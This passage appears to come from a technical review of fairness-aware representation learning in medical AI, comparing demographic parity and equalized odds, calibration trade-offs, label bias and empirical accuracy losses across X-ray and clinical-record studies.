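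Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds, and equalized odds has a practical advantage that demographic parity lacks. In Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, the question is what happens to a fixed model when a disease becomes more common in one group. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are calculated within the sick and within the healthy, so changing the mix of the two leaves both rates alone. The share flagged does change, because

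share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

Take a model with 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate in both groups:

| | Group A, 30% sick | Group B, 10% sick | Group B, after a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 38% | 26% | 32% |
| Share sick among the flagged | 63% | 31% | 50% |

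Asiaee and Aryan proved that when disease prevalence changes, a model that beats guessing in both groups cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change, unless the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. A model that satisfies equalized odds will still satisfy it without retraining. This guarantee assumes that sick patients look the same before and after the change, and that healthy patients do too. A new scanner or a shift towards milder cases can break that assumption.

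### Calibration and severity

The last row of the table shows the drawback, a familiar conflict with calibration by group. A flagged patient has a 63% chance of disease in group A but a 31% chance in group B, and class-conditional invariance extends this mismatch to every score.

Whether that is a fault depends on why the rates differ. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) points out that calibration by group ties each group's scores to that group's disease rate in the training data. It proposes calibrating all groups to one common rate instead, which removes the conflict with balanced errors. In the example above, with a common rate of 20%, a flagged patient in either group would get a risk of 50%. That risk is wrong for both groups if the true rates are 30% and 10%, but it makes sense if the rates differ only because of how the dataset was put together.

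Kina and Petersen tested a case of the accidental kind. They trained a network to find collapsed lungs on X-rays, using data in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, which is a treatment for it. On test images where drain and diagnosis went together, the network's AUC was 0.995. Where they didn't, it was 0.23, much worse than guessing. Recalibrating the scores separately for images with and without a drain brought both figures to 0.73 without changing the representation, so the disease information was already there. The test sets were small, with 100 images, and the fix requires knowing whether a drain is present whenever the model is used. Still, the result is a good reason to check the final layer before trying to remove group information from the representation.

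Class-conditional invariance can also remove real differences among patients with the same diagnosis. Petersen and colleagues note that one diagnosis often covers several subtypes or degrees of severity, which may be distributed differently across groups. In *Ethnicity and risk of death in patients hospitalised for COVID-19 infection*, a study from a UK hospital, 24.8% of South Asian patients had severe disease on admission, compared with 11.2% of White patients. Such differences can also be visible on chest CT. *Characterizing Race-Based Differences in Antisynthetase Syndrome Interstitial Lung Disease*, a small study of 56 patients with scans, found airways widened by scarring in 96.6% of Black patients and 73.1% of White patients with the same rare lung condition.

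If a network's features record severity, their distribution among sick patients will differ between two such groups, which violates class-conditional invariance. To satisfy it, the network has to represent some severe cases in one group like mild cases in the other, or stop recording severity. Invariance can also distort the model's confidence. If breast or fat tissue obscures the image more often in one group, a good model should be less confident in that group, but invariance pushes it towards equal confidence.

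Petersen and colleagues stress that a model can have equal error rates in two groups, meaning the same sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold in use, even if its representations and score distributions differ between the groups.

### Testing both kinds of invariance

The largest direct comparison is *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), which follows up the 2023 paper with new experiments. It covers five tables of personal data, with 1,800 training runs, and two chest X-ray tasks, with 60 runs. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly in images from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

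Parikh and colleagues used fair normalizing flows, in a marginal and a class-conditional version, because they needed a method that actually removes group information. In the tabular datasets, they varied the difference in outcome rates between groups by deleting positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. For the main results below, they deleted half of those cases, or half of the positive images of women in the X-ray tasks. They used the strongest penalty setting and averaged each result over three runs. The equalized-odds gap is in percentage points.

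| Task | Positive rate, lower / higher group | AUC: standard | AUC: marginal | AUC: class-conditional | Equalized-odds gap: standard | Gap: marginal | Gap: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US census | 6% / 31% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Occupation, Dutch census | 20% / 62% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Violent crime, US communities | 15% / 69% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
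| Credit default, Taiwan | 12% / 25% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Reoffending, US defendants | 24% / 54% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Edema, chest X-ray | 21% / 31% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Cardiomegaly, chest X-ray | 9% / 16% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

On the tabular data, marginal invariance behaved as the theory predicts. It cut the gap in flagged shares to between 1 and 5 points, but it lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 and widened the equalized-odds gap in four of the five cases. Class-conditional invariance lowered the AUC by at most 0.03 and narrowed the equalized-odds gap in four of the five cases. The exception was the crime data, where one group had fewer than 80 cases in a class, too few to match distributions reliably. Across all 2,040 evaluations, no model had a total error below the floor.

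Parikh and colleagues also tested the prediction about changing disease rates. They trained models on tables with equal rates in both groups and tested them with unequal rates. As the difference in rates grew, the marginal models' gap between groups in the share flagged rose from 2 to 19 points, while the class-conditional models' equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 5 points to 3.

In two smaller tests on the Dutch data, accuracy fell less when the constraint didn't cover the whole representation. Matching only the final scores across groups achieved the same demographic parity with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.71 for matching the representations. A looser approach, close to Kina and Petersen's training penalty, matched only the groups' average scores within each class. It kept the AUC between 0.88 and 0.90 but didn't improve equalized odds, because the groups' scores still differed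 in ways other than their averages.

The X-ray results look much better. Both kinds of invariance cost about 0.01 in AUC. Marginal invariance roughly halved the equalized-odds gap, and class-conditional invariance cut it by more than 80%. But calibration by group got worse, as Yang and colleagues had found for fairer X-ray models in 2024. The average predicted risks for edema, worked out from the reported calibration errors, show how:

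| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate of edema | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| Average risk, standard training | 20.5% | 29.6% |
| Average risk, marginal invariance | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| Average risk, class-conditional invariance | 25.5% | 28.6% |

With marginal invariance, the model predicted nearly the same average risk for both sexes, so it overestimated women's risk by about a third. The class-conditional version also overestimated it, but by less. Either version would mislead a doctor who reads the score as a probability, and the small change in AUC would not reveal the error.

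Strengthening the penalty also sometimes widened the gap between groups. The equalized-odds gap for edema was 10 points with standard training, 2 with marginal invariance at a medium weight, and 5 at the strongest weight. A plausible explanation is that the standard model flagged men too readily relative to women, a moderate penalty corrected this, and a strong one overcorrected.

### Why the X-ray models lost so little

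Parikh and colleagues leave this question to future work, but their probe results may help answer it. They trained several kinds of probe to recover the group from each representation and kept the best AUC. A useful comparison is the AUC for predicting the group from the true outcome alone, which is 0.5 plus half the difference in outcome rates between the groups.

| Task | Outcome alone | Standard | Marginal | Class-conditional |
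|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Occupation | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Violent crime | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Credit default | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Reoffending | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Edema | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Marginal invariance lowered the probe's score below the value in the first column, where perfect prediction becomes impossible, on all five tabular datasets but never on the X-rays. The standard X-ray models held a lot of information about sex that was unrelated to edema or heart size, and the method could discard much of it without affecting the disease signal. The tabular datasets had only four to seven columns, such as income, poverty and unemployment in the crime data, and in most of them little group information remained after accounting for the outcome.

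The comparison is rough because an imperfect model needs less information than the true outcome contains. This is probably why the class-conditional credit model could fall slightly below the value in the first column without losing AUC.

Smaller differences in disease rates must also have helped the X-ray models, but they can't be the whole explanation. The credit data had a difference of 13 points, close to the 10 points for edema, and marginal invariance still led to a loss of 0.07. Parikh and colleagues also favoured accuracy by keeping only versions of the X-ray models with at least 90% of the standard model's AUC on validation data, but this probably mattered little because the observed losses were far smaller than the rule allowed.

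How completely a method removes group information seems to matter more. In an exploratory test on edema, with natural disease rates and a single training run per setting, standard training had an AUC of 0.840 and a probe value of 0.96. LEACE, the linear projection method, kept the AUC at about 0.84 but left the probe value at 0.96. MMD penalties lowered the probe value to between 0.51 and 0.65 and the AUC to between 0.80 and 0.82. Obliviator, which guards against nonlinear probes, lowered the probe value to 0.50–0.51 and the AUC to about 0.75. Removing sex from the final score alone, with the representation unchanged, lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

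## When does removal cost nothing, or even help?

Removing group information lowers accuracy when that information would have helped the model diagnose the patients it is used on. Removal does not change accuracy when the information is irrelevant, and it can raise accuracy when the model learned a misleading association from it during training. Which of these applies depends on why group and diagnosis are correlated in the training data.

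### Three ways a dataset can be biased

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, divide the features of a medical image into two kinds. Disease features are the marks the disease leaves, such as the shape of a skin lesion. Group features show which group the patient belongs to, such as the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if someone who knows the disease features learns nothing more about the label from the group features. A dataset is biased when the disease looks different in different groups (a presentation disparity), when it is more common in one group (a prevalence disparity), or when doctors label the groups by different standards (an annotation disparity).

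Each kind of disparity can be a real difference that a model should use or an artefact that it should not learn.

| What differs | Real difference | Artefact | Remedy for the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later, so their disease looks more advanced | Collect better data |
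| How common it is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to dermatologists, which skews the share of positive biopsies | Collect more data, rebalance the classes or remove group information |
| How doctors label it | Doctors consider a patient's age when they diagnose osteoporosis from a CT scan | Software that extracts labels from radiology reports works better in English than in Spanish | Relabel the data consistently |

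To tell the two apart, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a clinic without the suspected unfairness and asking whether the difference would remain. Alzheimer's disease would still be more common in old age, so a model should read age from a brain scan, and training it to ignore age would make it worse. If age is hard to read from the scan, developers may even need to supply it. Developers can't answer the question from the data, because the real difference and the artefact in each row can produce the same statistics, so someone has to know how the patients reached the dataset and who labelled them.

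Real differences between groups and biased labels can occur together. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, a study of screening models for transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis (a heart disease), reports that the disease was about five times as common in Black patients as in all other racial groups in its cohort. The true ratio may be higher, because doctors in the United States miss or delay this diagnosis more often in Black patients. Removing all information related to race would therefore discard a real signal, but a model trained on the recorded diagnoses could reproduce the missed ones.

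Suppose an X-ray shows an ambiguous shadow. Among training patients with this shadow, half are in group A, where 60% are sick, and half are in group B, where 20% are sick. With a threshold of 50%, a model that can read the group from the image flags the shadow only in group A. A model without group information estimates a 40% risk for every patient with the shadow and flags none of them.

| Patients at the hospital that uses the model | Errors, model that reads the group | Errors, model without group information |
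|---|---|---|
| The difference is real: 60% of A and 20% of B are sick | 30% | 40% |
| The difference was an artefact: 40% of both are sick | 50% | 40% |

Both rows use the same two models and training data, but removal raises error by 10 points in one and lowers it by 10 in the other.

### Why removal cannot help on data from the same source

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) proved a general result for cases where training and test data come from the same distribution. The proof starts from two goals for fair representation learning, that it be effective and harmless. It is effective if standard training would have put group information into the representation and the fair method leaves none. It is harmless if, on the test data, the representation holds as much information about the label as the whole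 image does. The proof has four steps.

1. A representation that is independent of the group can use only disease features, because anything built on group features would reveal the group.
2. Effective removal requires biased training data. The proof assumes that standard training keeps whatever helps to predict the label and ignores the rest. On unbiased data, group features do not help, so standard training would ignore them and leave nothing to remove.
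3. Harmless removal requires unbiased test data. The information about the label in the whole image equals the information in the disease features plus whatever the group features add to it. A fair representation can hold at most the first amount, so it matches the whole image only if the group features add nothing.
4. If the training and test data share a distribution, both are biased or both are unbiased. Removal therefore cannot be effective and harmless at once.

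Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one dataset at random, which is the situation in the proof. Removal has no purpose if the data are unbiased, and if they are biased, it discards information that would have raised the test score. The theory therefore predicts a small loss on such a test, and that loss does not show whether the model would do worse on patients whose data are free of the bias.

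Unlike Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, the proof does not quantify the loss, but it covers all three kinds of disparity. The loss can be tiny if group features add little to the disease features. The proof concerns marginal invariance and complete removal, while most methods leave some group information behind.

### Which assumptions matter

The assumption in step 2 is doubtful for real networks. Parikh and colleagues' standard X-ray models held a great deal of information about sex that was unrelated to the disease. Such information can remain because nothing in training forces the network to discard it. Step 3 doesn't rely on this assumption, so complete removal still loses information when the test data are biased. But the conclusion that unbiased data leave nothing to remove does not hold. On such data, a method could discard useless group features without losing accuracy, though the gain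 in fairness would also be small if the final layer was not using them.

The proof is also about information, which a model can reliably turn into accuracy only with unlimited data. Suppose half of all patients with a certain shadow are sick, whatever their age, but the training set has only 12 such patients over 80, and 9 of them happen to be sick. A network that can read age may learn a risk of 75% for this group. A penalty that hides age would make the network rely on the pattern across all patients, which would bring its estimate closer to 50%. Restricting a model so that it doesn't learn chance patterns is called regularisation, and it often improves accuracy when data are scarce.

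Jones and colleagues accept that removal could help in this way when a model has too little data or training. They doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets. However, many medical datasets are small, and the groups of most concern are often the smallest in them, so the possibility is worth testing directly.

### What 660 training runs showed

How much removal costs may also depend on subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can tell a patient's group from the image. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured it by training networks to predict the group. These are the AUCs for the eleven pairs of dataset and attribute:

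| Images | Sex | Age (under 60 or older) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs (PAPILA) | 0.64 | 0.81 | |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.72 | 0.80 | |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k) | | | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford (CheXpert) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays, Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The 2025 experiments used the same eleven pairs. For each pair, the researchers trained models on the original data and on three altered versions. Each altered version changed only half of the images from sick patients in one group, by blurring them (presentation), deleting them (prevalence) or relabelling them as healthy (annotation). The researchers compared standard training, training with an adversary and training with a class-conditional adversary. They trained every combination five times, for a total of 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 runs. They did not alter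 the test images.

When the training data were also unaltered, removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it in both groups, as the proof predicts. The largest losses came where group membership was hardest to detect. With altered training data, removal helped mainly in the blurred version, where the group with the blurred images gained a few percentage points at most. These gains appeared only where group membership was easy to detect. Removal brought little benefit when the researchers had deleted or relabelled patients. Where group membership was hard to detect, some losses reached tens of points.

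The gain probably arose because blur occurred only in images of one group's sick patients. A standard model could learn to treat blur as a sign of disease, which fails on sharp test images. An adversary can use blur to recognise the group, so training the network against the adversary pushes it to ignore blur. When the group is hard to predict from the images, the features that reveal it may be mixed up with those that reveal the disease, and adversarial training then damages both.

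These results differ from the recommendations in *No Fair Lunch*, which suggested that removal might suit unfair differences in prevalence but found no general fix for unfair differences in presentation. Blurring is a much simpler change than late referral, so the experiment does not show that removal would correct differences in disease stage. The theory guarantees that a fair representation depends only on disease features, but not that training will find all the useful ones.

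Across all three alterations, the change in accuracy tended to rise with separability. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the altered group. With eleven data points, a tau of 0.60 means that about 44 of the 55 possible comparisons went in the expected direction. The trends were the same with the class-conditional adversary.

Separability is therefore a useful warning sign, but the evidence that it is a cause is weaker. The six most readable pairs all come from chest X-rays, and the other five all come from retina or skin photographs, so image type, dataset size and task difficulty could explain part of the correlation. Pairs from the same dataset are also not independent.

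The experiments provide little evidence that removal acts as a regulariser on small datasets. PAPILA is the smallest of the five datasets, and removal did not help there. But its groups were also hard to predict, and the researchers chose a penalty strong enough that the adversary did no better than always guessing the most common group. A weaker penalty might have given a different result.

### When doctors label one group differently

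Separability also determines who suffers from wrong labels. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this by splitting a model's prediction into two parts:

risk = P(patient is in A) × risk in A + P(patient is in B) × risk in B

Here each risk is the share of similar images labelled "sick", and each probability is the model's estimate of the patient's group from the image. Suppose doctors diagnosed early disease in group A but missed it in group B and recorded those patients as healthy. If the model can identify the group, it learns a risk of 100% for early disease in A and 0% in B, so it repeats the doctors' mistake. If it can't, it assigns both groups their average risk. When two-thirds of these images come from group A, the average is 67%, and the model finds early disease in both groups. When two-thirds come from group B, the average is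 33%, and the model misses early disease in both.

Hiding group membership can let a small, badly labelled group benefit from the correct labels of a larger one. It can also spread a large group's errors to everyone, and a comparison between groups would then show no gap.

The 2023 study of separability tested the first half of this with standard training. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy and tested on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any pair of groups with separability below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group as separability rose, and the other group was mostly unaffected.

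Group size also mattered in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue on mammograms. The groups were three makes of scanner, which a network could tell apart perfectly, and a random third of the images, which it could not distinguish from the rest. In one group at a time, the researchers relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense. They then set the classification threshold on validation images with either correct or similarly wrong labels.

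| Mislabelled group | Share of images | Sensitivity, correct training labels | After mislabelling, threshold from correct labels | After mislabelling, threshold from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 3% | 92% | 75% | 73% |
| GE | 8% | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic | 89% | 92% | 90% | 52% |
| Random third | 33% | 92% | 91% | 83% |

The two small, readable groups lost 13 to 17 points even with a well-chosen threshold, while the random third lost less than 1. In the Hologic result, by contrast, the network still ranked the images well, but the wrong validation labels pushed the threshold so high that the network missed nearly half of the dense breasts.

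Stanley and colleagues did not test any removal method. Their results suggest that hiding group membership could protect a small mislabelled group, but the adversaries in the 660 runs brought little benefit when half of one group's sick patients had wrong labels. The idea is sound in theory, though current methods have not yet provided this protection on medical images.

### When the test labels are wrong too

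Test labels usually come from the same records as the training labels, so a fairer model can lose measured accuracy by making correct diagnoses that are missing from the records. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in group B are sick, but doctors recorded only 20 of them as sick and overlooked early disease in the other 20. The standard model has learned to overlook early disease in group B too, while the fairer model detects it as it does in group A.

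| Group B | Standard model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 20 recorded as sick | 18 | 18 |
| Flagged among the 20 with overlooked disease | 2 | 16 |
| Flagged among the 60 healthy | 4 | 8 |
| Accuracy against the records | 92% | 74% |
| True accuracy | 76% | 86% |
| Sensitivity against the records | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 50% | 85% |

Measured against the records, a gain of 10 points looks like a loss of 18. The records also obscure the standard model's unfairness. If both models find 85% of sick patients in group A, whose labels are correct, the standard model seems to serve group B slightly better than group A, although it misses half of group B's sick patients.

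*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) tested this argument on simulated data and on records of US defendants. It treated the recorded reoffending labels as correct and then added bias against one group. Fairer classifiers often scored worse against the biased labels but better against the original ones. *ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal without simulating bias, on a school-performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) concludes that measuring a trade-off on biased labels is circular, because it sets fairness against past unfairness.

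But this argument is also circular, because it assumes that the groups really are alike. Wick and colleagues made that assumption in their main tests by giving both groups equal true rates. When they used data on defendants whose recorded rates differed, and treated that difference as real, enforcing equal rates at first lowered accuracy even against the correct labels. It helped only once the added label bias was large. In the invented example, if the 20 "overlooked" patients were in fact healthy, the fairer model's accuracy really would be 74%. The records would look the same whether those patients were sick or healthy.

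The type of labelling error also determines which fairness criterion can correct it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers groups with equal true disease rates, unlimited data and sick patients mislabelled at random in one group. It proves that training for the lowest error with equal true positive rates recovers the best classifier, provided that the labels are not too noisy and the mislabelled group is not too large. Random mislabelling leaves the measured true positive rate unchanged, because the patients still recorded as sick are a random sample of all the sick. But it raises the measured false positive rate, because the model correctly flags sick patients who are recorded as healthy. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so it rules out the best classifier.

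Class-conditional removal, which aims at equalized odds and sorts patients by their recorded diagnosis, can enforce the wrong target when those diagnoses are wrong. Missing patients are less of a problem. Blum and Stangl proved that, under similar conditions, equalized odds recovers the best classifier if some of one group's sick patients are absent at random and the labels are correct. *How to be fair?* (2024) similarly found that reweighting the training cases, a common remedy, corrected for missing patients but not for wrong labels.

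Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) make a related argument in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assuming correct labels. In their model, the measurements are noisier for one group, so its sick and healthy members are harder to tell apart. In their example, healthy people in the better-measured group score 0 on average and sick people score 4. In the other group the averages are 1 and 4, and the standard deviation is 1 throughout. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the most accurate thresholds are 2 and 2.5, which miss 2.3% and 6.7% of sick people. Lowering the second threshold to 2 equalises the miss rates but raises that group's average error from 6.7% to 9.1%.

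They proved that there is always some ideal distribution on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In this example, it is a distribution where healthy people in the second group also score 0. But a hospital's patients come from the real distribution, so the extra false alarms are real. Since such an ideal always exists and is not unique, its existence can't show that a particular loss is harmless. A more practical result is that a new measurement improves the trade-off whenever it adds information about the diagnosis, so a second test for the badly measured group may help more than changing the training.

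### Evidence of wrong labels in medicine

Medical data is likely to contain biased labels. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes how undertesting contributes: when a dataset lists untested patients as negative, the label may mean only that nobody ran the test. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that clinicians' judgement and limited resources also affect which diagnoses are recorded. It adds that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, differ in accuracy between racial groups, so labels that rely on their readings can inherit the error. The missed diagnoses of cardiac amyloidosis in Black patients are one example of label bias.

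A fairer diagnostic model may be more accurate than its test score suggests, but the supporting experiments used simulated bias, defendants' records and school results, not medical images with corrected diagnoses. A hospital that suspects underdiagnosis can check by having doctors relabel a random sample of cases from each group without seeing the recorded diagnosis, then scoring both models against the new labels. Relabelling a few hundred cases is far cheaper than relabelling a whole training set. If the fairer model is still less accurate on that sample, wrong labels do not explain the loss.

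## How large are the losses, and do other methods do better?

In theory, fair training can reduce accuracy a great deal or not at all, so the actual loss has to be measured in experiments. In the simplest experiments, researchers train a standard model and a fairer one on the same patients, then test both on other patients from the same source.

Many of these medical studies penalise group differences in a model's scores rather than in its representation. They are still relevant to fair representation learning because groups with the same distribution of representations also have the same distribution of scores. Removing group information from the whole representation is therefore a stricter requirement, and Parikh and colleagues lost less AUC when they matched only the scores.

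### Hospital records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, used records from Stanford's hospitals (198,644 patients), a US insurance database (8.1 million) and intensive care units in Boston (26,170). They predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days and readmission within 30 days. These are prognoses, not diagnoses, but the trade-off works the same way. Combining the databases, outcomes and sensitive attributes (age, sex and race) gave 25 settings. In each, they trained a standard network and then added six kinds of penalty, each at ten weights from 0.001 to 10. The penalties aimed at demographic parity, equalized odds, or equal scores across groups among only the patients who had the outcome.

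Penalties of the last two kinds lowered performance in every group, with few exceptions, and the loss grew with the penalty's weight. Calibration usually got worse too. Demographic parity penalties were less predictable. Some had almost no effect on performance, while others lowered it as much as the other penalties did.

The Stanford readmission data suggest why this result doesn't contradict the theory, in which demographic parity is the criterion that reduces accuracy. Readmission rates differed little between racial groups, from 4.4% to 5.8%, so flagging each group at the same rate required little loss of accuracy. The AUC differed much more, from 0.66 for Black patients to 0.78 for Asian patients and 0.80 for the mixed category "Other". Equalized odds at every possible threshold requires the same AUC in every group. If training can't raise the lowest AUC to 0.80, it can only meet the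 criterion by lowering the higher ones.

The AUC for predicting readmission did rise for one group, Black patients, from 0.66 to 0.69 with a demographic parity penalty of 3.6. But the test set was a random tenth of the data, so it included only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. Pfohl and colleagues point out that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, and that methods that impose fairness as an explicit constraint might lose less.

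### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared standard training with nine alternatives on almost 600,000 images from the Boston and Stanford X-ray collections. The models were trained to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding. Four methods aimed at equalized odds, including an adversary and an MMD penalty applied to the scores within each diagnosis. Three aimed to improve performance for the worst-off group. The other two were simple baselines: training a separate model for each group, and data balancing, which shows the network images from small groups more often so that all groups count equally.

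None of the more elaborate methods beat data balancing on any measure. To see how enforcing equality would affect performance, the researchers gradually raised the weights of three penalties. At high weights, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between racial groups closed, but the AUC fell sharply, calibration got worse, and no group improved on any measure without getting worse on another.

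The way the researchers selected models hid much of this accuracy loss at first. They picked the setting with the best worst-group AUC, which led to models with small penalties that had lost little accuracy but had hardly narrowed the gaps. The same method can therefore seem to reduce accuracy slightly or severely, depending on how its developers choose the penalty weight.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and when a radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the software had marked "no finding", 64% of those labels were right. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the group on which the models did worst, so part of the measured age gap may come from labeling errors.

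Newer X-ray studies found smaller losses. The 2024 study by Yang and colleagues and the one by Parikh and colleagues both closed most of a gap with little or no loss in AUC. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues closed the gaps completely, and closing the last part of a gap often reduces accuracy the most, as it did in Zhao and Gordon's census experiment.

### Two studies that found almost no loss

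Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, used data from Oxford's hospitals to train a model that screens emergency patients for COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs. They tested it on later Oxford patients and on patients from three other NHS hospital trusts in England. The adversary learned to predict a patient's ethnicity from the model's score and the true diagnosis, which pushed the model towards equalized odds. It did not take the representation as input.

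They measured unfairness as the standard deviations of sensitivity and false positive rate across ethnic groups. Both would be zero under equalized odds.

| Trust | Patients | AUC, standard | AUC, adversary | Spread in sensitivity (points) | Spread in false positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 3.87 → 2.24 | 5.74 → 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 4.90 → 4.80 | 3.61 → 3.61 |
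| Birmingham | 10,293 | 0.867 | 0.864 | 9.85 → 9.75 | 5.10 → 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 9.64 → 9.54 | 10.39 → 9.70 |

The AUC never fell by more than 0.010, but the fairness gains were often just as small. At each of the three outside trusts, the spread in sensitivity fell by 0.1 points. Bedfordshire had only 36 Black patients, about four of whom would have had COVID-19 at the trust's average rate. A single missed case would move that group's sensitivity by about 25 points, so a 0.1-point change in the spread is meaningless there.

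The adversary also had little data to learn from, since only 25 of the 701 COVID-19 cases in the training data were Black patients and 22 were South Asian. A second experiment pooled data from all four trusts and trained the model to hide which hospital a patient had attended. The result was similar: AUC fell from 0.905 to 0.902, and the spread in sensitivity between hospitals fell from 2.00 points to 1.73.

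The other study, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, is sometimes relevant to this debate but easy to misread. Its models predicted whether an emergency department would admit a patient, not whether the patient had a disease. Its debiasing did not remove group information either, since race, ethnicity and gender were among the inputs. The researchers tested two approaches on 160,016 visits to an adult hospital in Boston and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital:

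- Multicalibration adjusts a finished model's scores until, in every group and every band of scores, the average score is within 0.01 of the actual admission rate.
- Multi-objective training searches for models with high balanced accuracy and a low false negative rate in the group where that rate is highest. It offers no reward for making a well-served group worse.

They applied both to groups defined by race or gender alone and to combinations such as Asian women. With the combined groups, the average calibration error across groups fell from 0.083 to 0.065 at the adult hospital and from 0.111 to 0.080 at the children's hospital. The average false negative rate fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at the adult hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the children's hospital. Overall AUC stayed within 0.01 of the standard model's throughout.

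But at the children's hospital, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.67 to 0.64 when training targeted false negatives. This measure averages precision, the share of flagged patients whom the hospital admitted, over all levels of sensitivity. The loss came at very high thresholds, where the model flags only the patients it scores highest. Above 50% sensitivity, precision was almost unchanged.

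A loss like this can barely change the AUC, because AUC gives every pair of patients equal weight. Suppose a hospital admits 100 of 1,000 patients, and the 20 highest scores all belong to admitted patients. If ten of the other 900 patients move from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUC falls by only 10/900, or 0.011. But half of the 20 highest scores now belong to patients who will go home, and a hospital that reserves beds for the highest-scoring patients would notice that immediately.

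### Levelling down

In the hospital-record and X-ray comparisons, the strongest penalties narrowed gaps by making results worse, which is known as levelling down. Criteria such as equalized odds can lead to this because they require equal error rates without specifying how low those rates must be. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains that developers then look for the most accurate model that meets the criterion, and that this model often levels down.

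Suppose a model finds 90% of sick patients in group A and 60% in group B. Finding 90% in both would require a much lower threshold in group B, causing many more false alarms there, while finding 60% in both would miss far more disease in group A. The most accurate compromise usually lies in between, perhaps at 75%, so the groups become equal partly because the model misses more sick patients in group A.

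Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme version in photographs of celebrities' faces. They tested existing methods, including oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties and synthetic images, on 13 facial attributes, with men and women as the groups. All of them lowered accuracy in both the worse-served and the better-served group, although the standard fairness measures improved.

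Their explanation starts from a standard way of splitting a group's error on new images:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise comes from disagreement about the right label. Bias is the systematic error that remains whichever training sample is used, and variance is the error that comes from learning on one particular sample. A large network can classify its training images almost perfectly, so its bias is close to zero. Most image collections keep only one label per image, so noise counts as zero too. The remaining gap between groups is the difference in variance, which shows up only on new images. A penalty calculated on the training images has little to correct, because the network makes almost no errors on them in either group.

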